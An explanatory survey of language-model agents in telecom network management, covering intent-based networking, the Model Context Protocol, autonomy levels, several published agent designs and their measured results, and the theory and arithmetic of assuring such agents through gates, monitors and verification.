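# Language-model agents in network management: how they work and how far they can be assured

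## Network management and language-model agents

Network management keeps a communication network configured, running, fast enough for its users and closed to intruders. Staff at telephone companies, internet providers, cloud companies and other organisations with large networks install equipment and change its settings (configuration management), find and repair faults (fault management), monitor speed, delay and loss (performance management) and control who may reach what (security management). For decades they did this with monitoring software and written procedures. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) argue in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that this approach worked while networks changed slowly but suits modern networks less and less, because these mix several kinds of access, run much of their equipment as software and have to adapt quickly.

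Operators and researchers are now bringing agents into network management. An agent is a system in which a large language model works over several steps, using software tools and choosing its next action based on the results. Given a complaint in ordinary English, an agent might query a dozen routers, settle on a likely cause and change a setting to fix it.

### Domains, controllers and devices

Operators divide a large network into domains and manage each as a unit. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache et al., 2026) distinguishes four domains in a mobile network. The radio access network consists of the base stations that phones connect to. The transport network is the fibre and routers between sites. The core checks who a subscriber is, opens data sessions and tracks phones as they move. The edge and cloud domain hosts applications in data centres, some of them small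 and close to users. A video call may cross all four domains, and a network slice, which is a virtual network with its own performance guarantees that runs on shared equipment, may do so too.

Each domain has controllers, programs that track the domain's state and configure its equipment. In the Open RAN design for radio networks, one controller runs control loops that take less than a second, and another runs slower, policy-driven loops. A transport controller keeps a map of the whole transport network and computes routes centrally. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes accept a description of the desired state and adjust the running software until it matches. Management systems sit above the controllers and handle orders, alarms and services that span domains.

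A controller has to communicate with devices of many makes and ages. The means it needs include typed commands, several standard protocols and vendors' private interfaces (Zeng, 2025). Two common standards are NETCONF, a protocol for reading and editing a device's configuration, and YANG, a language for writing the data models used in those exchanges. A YANG model defines which settings exist and what values each may take, so software can use it to reject a malformed address. However, Feng (2026) points out that it does not express an operation's preconditions, its side effects or how to compensate for it afterwards. A change that satisfies the model can therefore still cut off network service to a town.

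### The management loop

Management is a cycle of observing the network, analysing its state, deciding, acting and checking the result. The usual template for this cycle is MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using a shared knowledge base), which grew out of research on self-managing computers in the early 2000s.

Suppose that an optical module, the part that turns electrical signals into light, is wearing out on a link between two towns. In the monitoring stage, the router at one end reports a growing number of corrupted packets. Such reports, along with logs and alarms, make up the network's telemetry. The analysis stage compares the errors with the traffic. The errors persist at four in the morning, when the link is nearly empty, so congestion is an unlikely cause. The light arriving at the far end has also grown dimmer. The planning stage decides to send traffic over a longer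 path and replace the module. The execution stage books a technician and raises the link's routing metric, a number that routers use to choose paths, so that they prefer other links. The knowledge base holds the information that every stage needs, such as the map of the network, the normal range for light levels and the record of earlier repairs.

Monitoring then resumes to check whether the losses have stopped and whether the detour can carry the extra load. The second check is easy to forget, but if the repair overloads the detour, it has moved the fault there instead of fixing it.

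### Intent, command and policy

Someone still has to set the loop's goals. The standard reference on this is *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), which engineers usually cite as RFC 9315. It is a consensus document of a research group, not an internet standard. It defines intent as a set of operational goals and outcomes "defined in a declarative manner without specifying ...". One of its examples is to maximize use of the network, even if this increases delay and loss, unless service has deteriorated by 20% or more from its historical average.

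An operator could deal with the failing link through a command, a policy or an intent. "Set the cost of port 3 to 500" is a command. "When errors on a link pass one in a thousand, move its traffic to the backup" is a policy, a rule made up of an event, a condition and an action. "Keep the hospital connected through any single failure, even if other customers slow down" is an intent. An operator who writes a command has already decided how to respond to the fault, and one who writes a policy has decided before the fault occurs, but one who writes an intent leaves that decision to the system.

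When two policies conflict, a policy system cannot resolve the conflict by itself because it has no information about what the rules were for. A statement of intent supplies that purpose. However, software must then do reasoning that a person would otherwise do, and Clemm and colleagues accept that the first version of an intent will often be vague or incomplete. They want the system to refine it in dialogue with the user, who confirms the result. The intent stays in force after the network is configured, and a network that met it at first may gradually stop doing so, which they call intent drift.

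Vendors use the term "intent-based" more loosely. *Agentic AI for Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm and Eckert, 2026) notes that many products sold under that label accept structured requests through a programming interface and leave the operator to work out a strategy. Clemm and Eckert see language models as a way to close that gap, since a model can take a request in the user's own words and ask about anything ambiguous. They also concede that some of the promised benefits are still unproven.

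### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text, which takes text as input and produces a continuation. The model cannot communicate with a router by itself, so an ordinary program around it does that.

The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software, such as a request for the error counters of port 3 on a router. The program carries out the call, adds the result (the observation) to the prompt and runs the model again. It repeats this until it receives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or cost.

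With the failing module, an agent might request the alarms, then the error counters, then the light levels at both ends, and finally a change to the routing cost. Nobody specified this sequence in advance. If the light levels had been normal, the agent might have requested the history of recent configuration changes next.

Instructions, calls and observations accumulate in the model's context, the text it can process at one time. Context has a fixed maximum size and is normally discarded when the task ends. To use information from last month's repair, an agent needs persistent memory. The program stores notes in a file or database and copies the relevant ones, including any that are mistaken, into later prompts.

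The harm an agent can do depends mostly on its authority scope, meaning the devices it may reach, the operations it may invoke and the state it may observe. Read authority lets it query the network, and write authority lets it make changes. If a prompt tells the model to leave the core network alone, the model may fail to follow that instruction. If the agent's credentials do not work on the core network, the limit holds whatever the model produces.

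Unlike an agent, a fixed script follows only the steps and branches its author chose. It does the same thing each time under the same conditions, and a colleague can read it before it runs. It also fails or does the wrong thing in cases its author did not foresee. A predictive model trained for one task might take a month of light-level readings and return the probability that a module will fail within a week. Engineers can measure its accuracy on past failures, and a person or a script decides what to do with the prediction. Belter and Głąbowski describe this as the older role of AI in networks, where final authority stayed with people or deterministic software. An agent's output may be a diagnosis, a question to the user or a change to forty routers, so it is much harder to list in advance what to test.

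Agents will not make the other two obsolete. One network can produce thousands or even millions of items of raw telemetry a second. Clemm and Eckert expect this to be more than language models can process for the foreseeable future, unless other software first cuts the volume by several orders of magnitude. They therefore leave most anomaly detection to other kinds of AI and have the agent use the filtered results, plan and validate.

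### The Model Context Protocol

Each tool needs a connection between the agent's program and an outside system, and building these connections one at a time is slow. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2024, gives them a common format. It has spread quickly. The project's blog reported in July 2026 that the protocol's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

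The application that runs the language model is the host. Inside it, a client handles the connection to a server, which offers the tools. In network management, the server might provide access to a controller. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a schema that specifies the arguments, such as a router's name and a port number, and usually a description in ordinary language. The host puts these entries into the prompt. When the model produces a call, the client passes it to the server, which performs the operation and returns the result through the client. If an argument is out of range, the server returns an explanation that the model can use to correct the call and retry.

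The Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs and control access. It recommends but does not require that a human be able to refuse calls, so an agent that changes router settings without supervision can conform to the protocol. The protocol keeps no session between calls. If several calls belong together, the server issues an identifier that the model must repeat in each later call. An identifier for a half-finished configuration change would therefore pass through the model's context, and the specification advises servers to check the caller's authorisation each time they receive an identifier.

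*Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by engineers from Huawei, Nokia and three European operators, proposes labelling each tool with its operation type, its risk level, whether it needs human approval and whether it supports rollback, the return of the network to an earlier known state. The engineers also complained that the protocol's long-lived connections made it hard to spread work over many servers. The version of the protocol released three weeks later removed that difficulty.

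Feng's more basic objection is that a tool's description is prose, and the model relies on its general understanding of that prose to decide when and how to call the tool. Feng considers this sufficient for simple operations but not for managing networks, and proposes an additional layer to supply what is missing. The objection is fair, because the model can't learn from a description such as "sets the routing cost of a link" whether other links have enough capacity for the diverted traffic. But the protocol allows, without requiring, the server's author to put that check inside the tool and have the tool refuse the call if the check fails.

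### Levels of autonomy

The industry uses a scale from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, to measure how much of the management loop it has automated. The scale scores five activities. Four correspond roughly to the loop: awareness of the network's state, analysis, decision and execution. The fifth, intent, is the setting of goals. The grid below follows TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024); "shared" means people and systems do the task together.

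| Level | Name | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | High autonomy | System | System | System | System | Shared |
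| 5 | Full autonomy | System | System | System | System | System |

At level 3, an engineer still helps diagnose the failing module and choose the detour. At level 4, the system does both and applies the change, and the engineer's role is to help set the goal. TM Forum describes this as a shift from human-defined automation to autonomous decision-making, and suggests using generative AI to turn customers' plain-language requests into formal intent. But its level 4 target for fault management is more modest than the grid. The system should handle at least 90% of the sub-scenarios automatically, and a person still reviews certain remote repairs.

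The word "shared" can cover very different amounts of human involvement. 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, uses a similar grid and leaves the pattern of collaboration to the individual scenario, according to its text as reproduced in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*. "Shared" could therefore describe both a person who approves each change and a person who glances at a weekly summary.

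A level also applies to one scenario, such as fault management in the radio network. Only level 5 covers every scenario. An operator can therefore announce level 4 for one job while most operators remain between levels 2 and 3 overall (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). The grid records who performs a task but doesn't measure how well the system performs it.

### Assurance

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its requirements and stays within its limits. Network engineers also use the word more narrowly to mean monitoring whether a network is delivering a service or fulfilling an intent. This monitoring can supply evidence for assurance in the broader sense, but a network can meet every target while the agent managing it has the authority to take a disastrous action later.

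Before deployment, engineers can gather evidence by running the agent on recorded faults or in a laboratory network. They can sometimes also prove that a proposed configuration preserves an invariant, a property that must hold in every network state, such as the separation of two customers' traffic. This evidence applies only to the version they tested and the conditions they considered. During operation, they can require an action to pass a gate, a check outside the agent, before it takes effect, and use a monitor to watch what follows.

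Both are necessary because a decision that was sound when made can become unsound. Suppose an agent moves traffic off the failing link at noon, after confirming that the detour has spare capacity. At one o'clock an energy-saving program, working as designed, switches off part of the detour. The assumption behind the noon decision no longer holds, and no test of the agent alone would have revealed the problem. Belter and Głąbowski want the system to record such assumptions with each decision and monitor for changes that invalidate them. A digital twin, a model kept synchronized with the real network, can forecast an action's effects, but they treat permission to act under present conditions as a separate question.

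Their precedent is the Simplex architecture from safety-critical control, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. This requires a simple controller that can be trusted. Such a controller is harder to provide in a network with several domains, because other controllers may already have acted on the state that the fallback would change.

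## Published designs for agents in the management loop

In a design for an agent in the management loop, a language model handles some stages of the loop and ordinary software handles the rest. The model's output is harder to test in advance than ordinary software's, so how far a design can be assured depends largely on which stages the model handles and what happens when it gets one wrong.

### One request from start to finish

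An invented example shows the stages. At six in the evening an operator types, "Keep the hospital's video link under 20 ms of delay tonight, and cut energy use at the cell sites by 10%." The city has 40 cell sites, which together use 400 kWh a night. Each site has a spare carrier, an extra frequency band needed only at busy times. Switching off one spare carrier overnight saves 4 kWh.

| Stage | Input | Output |
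|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The operator's sentence | Fields: hospital video link; at most 20 ms; 20:00 to 06:00; at most 360 kWh; delay takes priority |
| Feasibility check | The fields, the current delay (14 ms) and a traffic forecast | Feasible: 12 quiet sites can switch off their spare carriers, which saves 48 kWh and should raise the delay to 17 ms |
| Plan | The feasible target | Switch off six carriers, measure for 15 minutes, switch off six more; undo if delay passes 18 ms; restore everything at 06:00 |
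| Tool selection | The first step and the list of tools | A tool call to the radio controller, with six site numbers and an end time |
| Change | The tool call | The controller's acknowledgement |
| Observation | Telemetry from the next 15 minutes | Delay is 16 ms, so the plan can continue |
| Memory write | The record of the night | A note: 12 carriers off, delay peaked at 17 ms, 47 kWh saved |

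The sentence is harder to interpret than it looks. It does not specify whether 20 ms is an average or a maximum for every packet, whether the delay is one-way or round-trip, or what baseline the 10% is measured against. A model can fill in all the fields anyway, and the result will look complete.

Errors in tool selection can be just as hard to notice. If the model writes site 71 instead of site 17, the call is still valid, even if site 71 serves the hospital. The controller's acknowledgement means only that it accepted the change. The effect on delay takes minutes to measure, and nobody knows the energy saving until morning.

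*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of data use in Open RAN, describes a design whose memory stores each past intent with the policy chosen and how well that policy worked. Such a record can be true and still mislead. If it comes from a quiet Tuesday night but omits that traffic was low, an agent that retrieves it on the evening of a football match will start from a bad plan.

### Selection, generation and computation

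*SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 139 families of papers on this kind of decision-making in networks, where a family is all the versions and reports of one piece of work. It distinguishes three ways a step can produce its output. In selection, the step returns one item from a list that other software supplies, which may include "reject" or "ask the operator". In generation, the step constructs something that was not on a list, such as a configuration or a plan. In computation, a rule or a solver works out the answer from conditions written in a formal language. For the hospital request, a model could generate the fields, a program could compute whether 12 carriers are enough, and a model could select the tool.

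Generation appears in 94 of the families, selection in 76 and computation in 67, and 83 families combine at least two of them.

Selection seems safer than generation, because a model that picks from a list cannot invent a cell site. But it can do no better than its list. In the notation of Li and colleagues, let *K* = 1 when the list contains an acceptable answer and *K* = 0 when it does not. Then

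Pr(acceptable answer) = Pr(*K* = 1) × Pr(acceptable answer | *K* = 1).

Suppose the list of energy plans contains a good one on 90% of nights, and the model picks a good one on 95% of those nights. The overall success rate is 85.5%, and improving the model cannot raise it above 90%.

The reviewers also asked which component performs each of three checks. That component is the check's owner, and it may be the model itself. An observation check makes sure the data behind a decision is present, current and consistent. Two sources might disagree, for example, about whether a carrier is on. A feasibility check tests whether the network can meet all parts of the request together. A coverage check detects when the list contains no acceptable answer.

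Relying on a model to notice when a problem has no valid answer is risky, because success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Li and colleagues gave a decision engine called Jev 48 service requests that no contract on the list suited, and it correctly asked for new candidates in 45 of them. They also gave it 120 routing problems with no feasible route, and it escalated only 4.

For several of their tasks, a conventional rule-based program took under a millisecond to satisfy every condition they measured. They had built those tasks so that a rule could cover them completely, which is often not possible with real intents. Still, once a model has turned the hospital request into numbers, there is little reason to have it do the calculations as well.

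### IntAgent: tools inside the core network

The 5G core includes a standard component, the network data analytics function, that collects data from other parts of the core and returns analyses such as load forecasts. Soliman, Refaey and colleagues (2026) put an agent's tools inside this function in *IntAgent*. They object that earlier designs assumed ready-made tools and an abstract picture of the network, whereas an agent attached to the analytics function can use live data in a standard form.

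The agent runs on Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol. Different tools fetch data, check feasibility, analyse performance, schedule changes, and manage policies and data sessions. Another set has a second language model write and run Python code. The last set validates the arguments of tool calls and asks a person to confirm any change that could affect the network.

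Soliman and colleagues demonstrated an agent on a simulated network with ten phones. When asked to predict memory use from 500 recent readings, the agent wrote code, trained a forecasting model and reported that the model explained about 75% of the variation in the test data. Another request was to raise the data rate of a streaming slice by 20% between 4:27 and 4:30 p.m. on weekdays. The agent found the slice's settings, ran a feasibility check, computed the new rate and scheduled the change.

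The model interprets the request, plans, chooses tools and evaluates the results. The feasibility checker and the scheduler are separate tools, but the model has to call them. The feasibility check is the fourth of seven steps in the model's instructions, and nothing in the published pseudocode forces the model to perform it. The pseudocode also runs each tool call before checking the result for a safety violation and requesting a person's confirmation, whereas the accompanying text puts confirmation before the change. An implementation that followed the pseudocode would switch off the hospital's neighbouring carriers before the operator saw the request for confirmation.

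This matters more because the model hallucinated regularly, according to Soliman and colleagues, who suspect its small size was the cause. They also found that the agent took many unnecessary steps on simple requests.

### An orchestrator and two specialists

*Agentic AI Empowered Intent-Based Networking for 6G* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. An orchestrator receives the request and consults a radio specialist, which recommends a frequency band. The orchestrator passes that recommendation to a core-network specialist, which picks the node that will carry the traffic. The orchestrator then reviews the two choices together and calls a tool to set up the slice. The specialists have no tools. A program inserts the state of the network into their prompts so that they don't have to guess it.

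The prompts also contain the engineering limits. The radio specialist should prefer very high frequencies in sectors with more than 10,000 active users and warn when load passes 80%. The core specialist should use nodes close to the user when the latency limit is under 10 ms and confirm that a node's computing load is below 85%. Fixed software parses the model's output and stops the process after ten rounds, but it enforces none of these limits.

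Jiang and colleagues tested the design on 12 requests in a mock network. A request scored 1 if the chosen sector, band and node all matched an expert's choices, and one half if two of the three matched. The design averaged 0.67 and took 3.8 seconds per decision. A single agent averaged 0.62, took 0.8 seconds and processed about a seventh as much text. Over 12 requests, the difference in scores adds up to roughly half a point, the same as one request improving from two matching choices to three.

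Jiang and colleagues' most useful finding came from a failure in which the core specialist kept choosing the fastest node even for traffic that could wait, such as smart-meter readings. The prompt called regional data centres "acceptable" for such traffic, so the model used them only as a last resort. After the wording was changed to "prefer", "avoid" and "mandate" and worked examples were added, the average rose from 0.667 to 0.708. The figure of 0.917 in their discussion is a projection, and the measured gain is again half a point. Although the gain is small, it is worrying that one adjective could change a network's placement policy.

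The mock network has five sectors, three bands and four nodes, which give at most 60 combinations. A short program could test all of them against the limits. Jiang and colleagues say that the hard part is extracting the requirements from ordinary language, not solving the problem once the requirements are known, but their design gives both jobs to the model.

One request, for a link to an ambulance on a rural road, also shows what happens without a coverage check. The paper defines the requested class of service as needing less than 10 ms of latency, but the fastest node available to that road was 25 ms away. The system chose a configuration anyway, and the answer counted as a perfect match because the expert had chosen the same one. It fell short of the paper's threshold for engineering quality, but the system should have told the operator that the network could not meet the request.

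### A contract between the model and the radio network

*Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (Bimo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two models handle language. A small one turns the conversation with the operator into structured fields, and a larger one compares those fields with the conversation and sends back errors for correction. The system then writes an intent contract in a TM Forum format. The contract names the cell and slice, the kind of change, its size and the control mechanism to use.

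Fixed software carries out the remaining steps. An application on the slower Open RAN controller uses the slice's live and past traffic to convert a percentage into a target in megabits per second. It compares the target with a table of the cell's past performance and stops the request if the target seems unachievable. An application on the faster controller then adjusts the slice's share of radio capacity every second to hold the target, without using a language model.

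Bimo and colleagues tested the translation on 500 requests of their own. The contract design got 499 right, compared with 484 for their earlier design, which sent one model's output straight to the network. Some of the earlier design's 16 errors were badly formatted, while others were well-formed policies that did something other than what the operator asked. They rightly consider the well-formed errors more dangerous, because a format check doesn't catch them.

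The abstract promises "deterministic safety guarantees", but the contract ensures only that the network does what the contract specifies. If the models misread a 5% cut as a 50% cut, the contract is still valid, and the cell's history may well show that a 50% cut is achievable. Only the second model can keep a misreading out of the contract, and it let one of the 500 through.

In the demonstration on a simulated radio network, the operator asked for a 20% cut in one slice's traffic for ten minutes, and the system reduced it from 22 to 18 megabits per second. Two minutes later the operator asked for a 50% cut in another slice, and the new policy replaced the old one, which still had eight minutes to run. Bimo and colleagues present the test as evidence that the system adapts to several intents. But an operator with two goals for the same evening, as in the hospital example, would want to be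 sure that the second had not cancelled the first.

### Drafts before the internet research group

Engineers have also proposed architectures to the Network Management Research Group, which published the definition of intent in RFC 9315. The proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless renewed. The three described below are individual submissions that the group has not adopted.

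*Motivations and Problem Statement of Agentic AI for network management* (Hong, Youn and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model chooses tools and arguments by probability, while a router executes exactly what it receives, so a typing error in an address can disrupt a whole network. In the paper's worked example, an agent handles a request for a private network between London and Paris. It looks up the kind of service in a knowledge base, then divides the work into generating a configuration, validating it with a digital twin, and distributing it.

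Hong and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that existing automation tools have no layer able to judge the meaning of an agent's output before it reaches the network. VeriFlow, one of the systems in the review by Li and colleagues, checks whether forwarding rules preserve invariants, regardless of who wrote the rules. Operators lack an arrangement that requires an agent's output to go through such tools.

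*Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network agent that divides an intent among task agents and existing management functions, with a digital twin for trying out changes. The team includes staff from Huawei, China Mobile, Telefónica and China Unicom. The May 2026 revision was set to expire on 22 November 2026.

*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes the most cautious of the three designs. The language model only recommends configurations. Software outside it validates them against the YANG model and applies access rules, with each agent registered as a separate user with its own permissions. A person then approves, modifies or rejects the result. Cui and colleagues ask how to make this review more than a "procedural confirmation", but don't answer the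 question. Each recommendation includes a confidence score to help the reviewer, but the same module produces both the score and the configuration. If the module were confident in a wrong configuration, the reviewer would see it with a high score.

Drafts change quickly. In a February 2026 text, Cui and colleagues built the framework around the Model Context Protocol and a protocol for communication between agents, but by July they required neither. An even earlier version was briefly a research-group document because a co-chair of the group had approved it by mistake, according to the history of IETF's *A Framework for LLM-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which also records a proposal to fix the error by marking that version dead.

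### Time budgets and queues

A correct decision can still come too late. The faster Open RAN controller has between about 10 ms and 1 second per cycle to collect data, wait for the model, make the change and observe the result. Bimo and colleagues' models take 11.8 seconds to handle a simple request. The delay does no harm in their design because the loop that runs every second does not wait for the models. Anyone proposing to put a model inside that loop would have to show that the model was fast enough.

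Of the 139 families that Li and colleagues reviewed, 50 claim that their system fits a control loop or a time budget. Only four support the claim with a measurement that covers the same part of the process as the budget. Nine families report how long the slowest 5% of decisions take, or a stricter figure, and four report how often the system met its deadline. All four supported claims come from families that combine computation with selection or generation. The 72 families with no computation step make 22 of the 50 claims, none of them supported.

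An unsupported claim may still be true, and other papers might support their claims more often. To check the second possibility, the reviewers drew a random sample from outside their collection and obtained the text of 98 papers. They estimated that 32% of papers outside the collection make a claim about a loop and 6.5% support it, compared with 36% and 2.9% in the main collection.

They then tested what could go unnoticed without the missing measurements. On a small network of eight routers, they fixed the change to be made and used a timer in place of a language model to vary only how long the decision took. When decisions took half a second and requests came one at a time, all 300 requests met a 10-second budget, which included confirming that traffic had moved to the right path. When requests arrived at random, about five a second, and only one decision could be made at a time, none met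 the budget and the median request took 234 seconds.

The reason is simple arithmetic. A slot that spends half a second on each decision clears two requests a second. If five arrive, the queue grows by three every second. The usual measure of load is

ρ = λ*S*/*c*,

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, *S* the time that each decision occupies a slot and *c* the number of slots. Here ρ is 4.992 × 0.5 / 1, or about 2.5, and a queue can keep up only if ρ is below 1. The measurements ran from 60 to 260 seconds after the start. A request that arrived halfway through, at 160 seconds, would have found about 480 others ahead of it. At half a second each, those take 240 seconds, close to the median that Li and colleagues measured.

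Half a second is not necessarily too slow, since three slots would have brought ρ down to 0.83. Human operators do not type five requests a second, although a fault that sets off alarms on hundreds of routers might produce that many. At the 3.8 seconds per decision that Jiang and colleagues report, one slot can handle fewer than 16 requests a minute. Whether that is enough depends on the arrival rate, and only 48 of the 139 families report any operational load.

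Keeping ρ below 1 does not ensure that requests finish on time either. In a companion test on moving and scaling software in a small data centre, decisions took a tenth of a second, and 76% of isolated requests met a 2-second budget. When requests arrived fast enough to keep the slot about 95% busy, only 18.6% met it. In both tests the queue ran in real time, but the researchers added execution times from earlier measurements instead of carrying out every change again. The results therefore leave out any interference between simultaneous changes.

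Some counts in the review are more reliable than others. Before discussing their answers, the two human coders agreed more than 98% of the time on whether a paper reported deadlines or the slowest decisions. They agreed only 28% of the time on operational load and 39% on queueing.

The figures on who owns each check are weaker still. Two language models reread 129 of the families, and both found a coverage check in 43 of them and an observation check in 40, while the published table lists 11 and 9. The models' agreement with the table on whether a check was present ranged from 0.10 to 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues therefore decline to estimate how common the checks are. Their abstract still reports that only two of the 72 families without a computation step have a named owner for the coverage check, a figure that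 deserves little weight.

### What a design paper can show

A working demonstration shows that a design's parts can work together. IntAgent showed that a small model on an ordinary computer can use the analytics function of a 5G core to schedule a policy change, which had been uncertain. A paper can also measure the effect of a single design choice. When Jiang and colleagues removed the repeated cycle of acting and reading the result, the match with the expert fell from 0.67 to 0.54 and the engineering score fell from 0.75 to 0.55. Removing the specialists caused a smaller loss.

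Of the 139 families, 48 include a comparison with conventional software, which is especially informative. Jiang and colleagues' rule-based program reached the same engineering score as their agents in a tenth of a second. It scored much lower on matching the expert, at 0.46, because it missed requests that used unfamiliar words, such as "instantaneous connectivity" for low delay. This is good evidence for letting a model read the request, but rather weak evidence for letting it choose the configuration.

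Design papers give an operator much less information about how often a system would fail in service. Two successful demonstrations don't establish a failure rate. Bimo and colleagues' system translated 499 of 500 test requests correctly. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 requests a day could expect about two wrong translations daily, or as many as eleven at the pessimistic end of the paper's 95% interval. This estimate applies only if the operator's staff write requests like the ones in the test. It also covers only translation, and a correct translation can still lead to a bad change if the cell's history doesn't predict tonight's conditions well.

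Some designs are published without measurements. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of agents for every phase of an optical network's life, from planning to decommissioning, and presents it as a conceptual roadmap. Such a paper can make a good case for a division of labour, as the Internet-Drafts do, but its claims about reliability are still predictions.

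IntAgent, the three-agent design and the contract framework all ran on simulated or mock networks, while Meta's Confucius system runs on a live one. Other researchers could learn more by rerunning the designs under harder conditions, but they would first have to rebuild most of the systems in the literature, since only 34 of the 139 families link to public code.

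## Theory of the assurance problem

Engineers were proving properties of automatic controllers long before language models existed, and operators have always run networks on imperfect software, so the claim that agents are harder to assure needs justification. It rests on four capabilities that an agent combines: it interprets goals stated in ordinary language, chooses actions with a learned model, calls general-purpose tools and remembers past tasks. Each capability weakens an assumption behind ordinary verification. Engineers can handle any one of them, but their methods usually depend on the others being absent.

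### The loop as equations

Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the network at step *t*: its configuration, its traffic and the condition of its equipment. Let *o*(*t*) be the part of that state that the agent observes through telemetry, *a*(*t*) the action it takes, *m*(*t*) the contents of its persistent memory and *g* the goal as the model has interpreted it. Then

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

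*a*(*t*) = π(*g*, *o*(*t*), *m*(*t*))

*m*(*t*+1) = *U*(*m*(*t*), *o*(*t*), *a*(*t*)).

The function *f* describes how the network responds, π is the policy (the language model and the program around it), and *U* is the rule for writing notes. In the example of the failing optical module, the action raises a link's routing metric, *f* moves the traffic to the detour, and *U* might add a note that the detour handled the extra traffic. In a real network, *f* also depends on faults, customers and other controllers, which the first equation leaves out.

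To verify a controller, engineers define a set of safe states and try to prove that *x* never leaves it. The proof requires a fixed definition of "safe", a known π, a complete list of possible actions and a known starting point. If the agent has memory, the starting point must include *m*, because the next action depends on both *x* and *m*. Two identical networks with identical faults can receive different repairs because their agents kept different notes.

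| Capability | Assumption it weakens | Usual remedy | Why the remedy fails in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting intent | The specification is fixed | A person approves the formal version | The agent may reinterpret the goal mid-task, using old notes |
| Learned policy | The controller is known | Give it a short menu and check every item | General tools make the menu endless |
| General tools | The set of effects is closed | Read the script before it runs | There is no script, since each call depends on the last result |
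| Persistent memory | Past tasks do not matter | Inspect the rule that uses the stored data | The model applies notes written in prose, without a rule to inspect |

The assumption of a fixed specification is easy to overlook because it used to be reasonable. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for building self-adaptive software and keeping the argument for its safety up to date. The method assumes that the system's requirements are correct, which is sensible when engineers are responsible for writing them. But when a model derives *g* from an operator's sentence, *g* may be wrong, and even a flawless proof that the network satisfies *g* will not reveal the error.

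*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) addresses the known controller and the closed set of effects. Suppose a tester can only query an agent and look at its responses. If the agent's context holds *L* entries and each can take *B* + 1 values, a tester who must be right about every possible agent needs at least (*B* + 1)^*L* + *L* − 1 queries. For ten entries with ten possible values each, that is about ten billion. Even if the tester can read the agent's full description, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

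An agent is harder to assure if its tools can run arbitrary programs. Suppose an agent runs some program *p* and, if *p* ever finishes, runs a harmful program *q*. The agent is safe exactly when *p* never finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program will finish. A list of approved tools doesn't help if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the harmful program can then be passed to it as data. An agent that can only set routing metrics has no interpreter, but IntAgent has one, which it uses to run Python code written by a second model.

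The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper is stronger than its theorems. They prove that no procedure can correctly decide for every agent whether it is safe, but an engineer may still be able to verify a particular agent that has six simple tools. They also prove that safety is decidable when the context, stored values and running time are all bounded and harm has a checkable definition. An operator would probably gain more by removing the interpreter than by studying the model.

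Memory makes the deployed system different from the one engineers tested. A laboratory test may begin with an empty memory, whereas an agent six months into service begins each task with whatever *U* has written. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that stored material can become "silently authoritative", meaning that a passing remark or a guess is saved and later treated as established fact. They therefore want safety tests to cover whole sequences of interactions.

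### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that a model that completes each step correctly with probability *p* can complete about ln *s* / ln *p* steps before its overall success rate falls to *s*. At 99% reliability per step, the success rate falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate is constant and that the model never corrects itself.

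Out of 1,000 runs of the 20-step task, about 182 go wrong. If a gate catches 95% of these faulty runs, it misses about 9. Fewer than 1% of all runs then end in an undetected fault, which might be good enough for many jobs.

The 95% figure holds only if the gate's mistakes are independent of the agent's. Suppose both use a memory that lists the detour's capacity as 40 gigabits per second when it is really 10. The agent plans with the wrong number, and the gate approves the plan using the same number. The agent still produces 182 faulty runs, but if half of them come from shared records like this one, and the gate catches only a tenth of those, about 86 get through instead of 9.

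A wrong value is also harder to notice than an obvious failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%.

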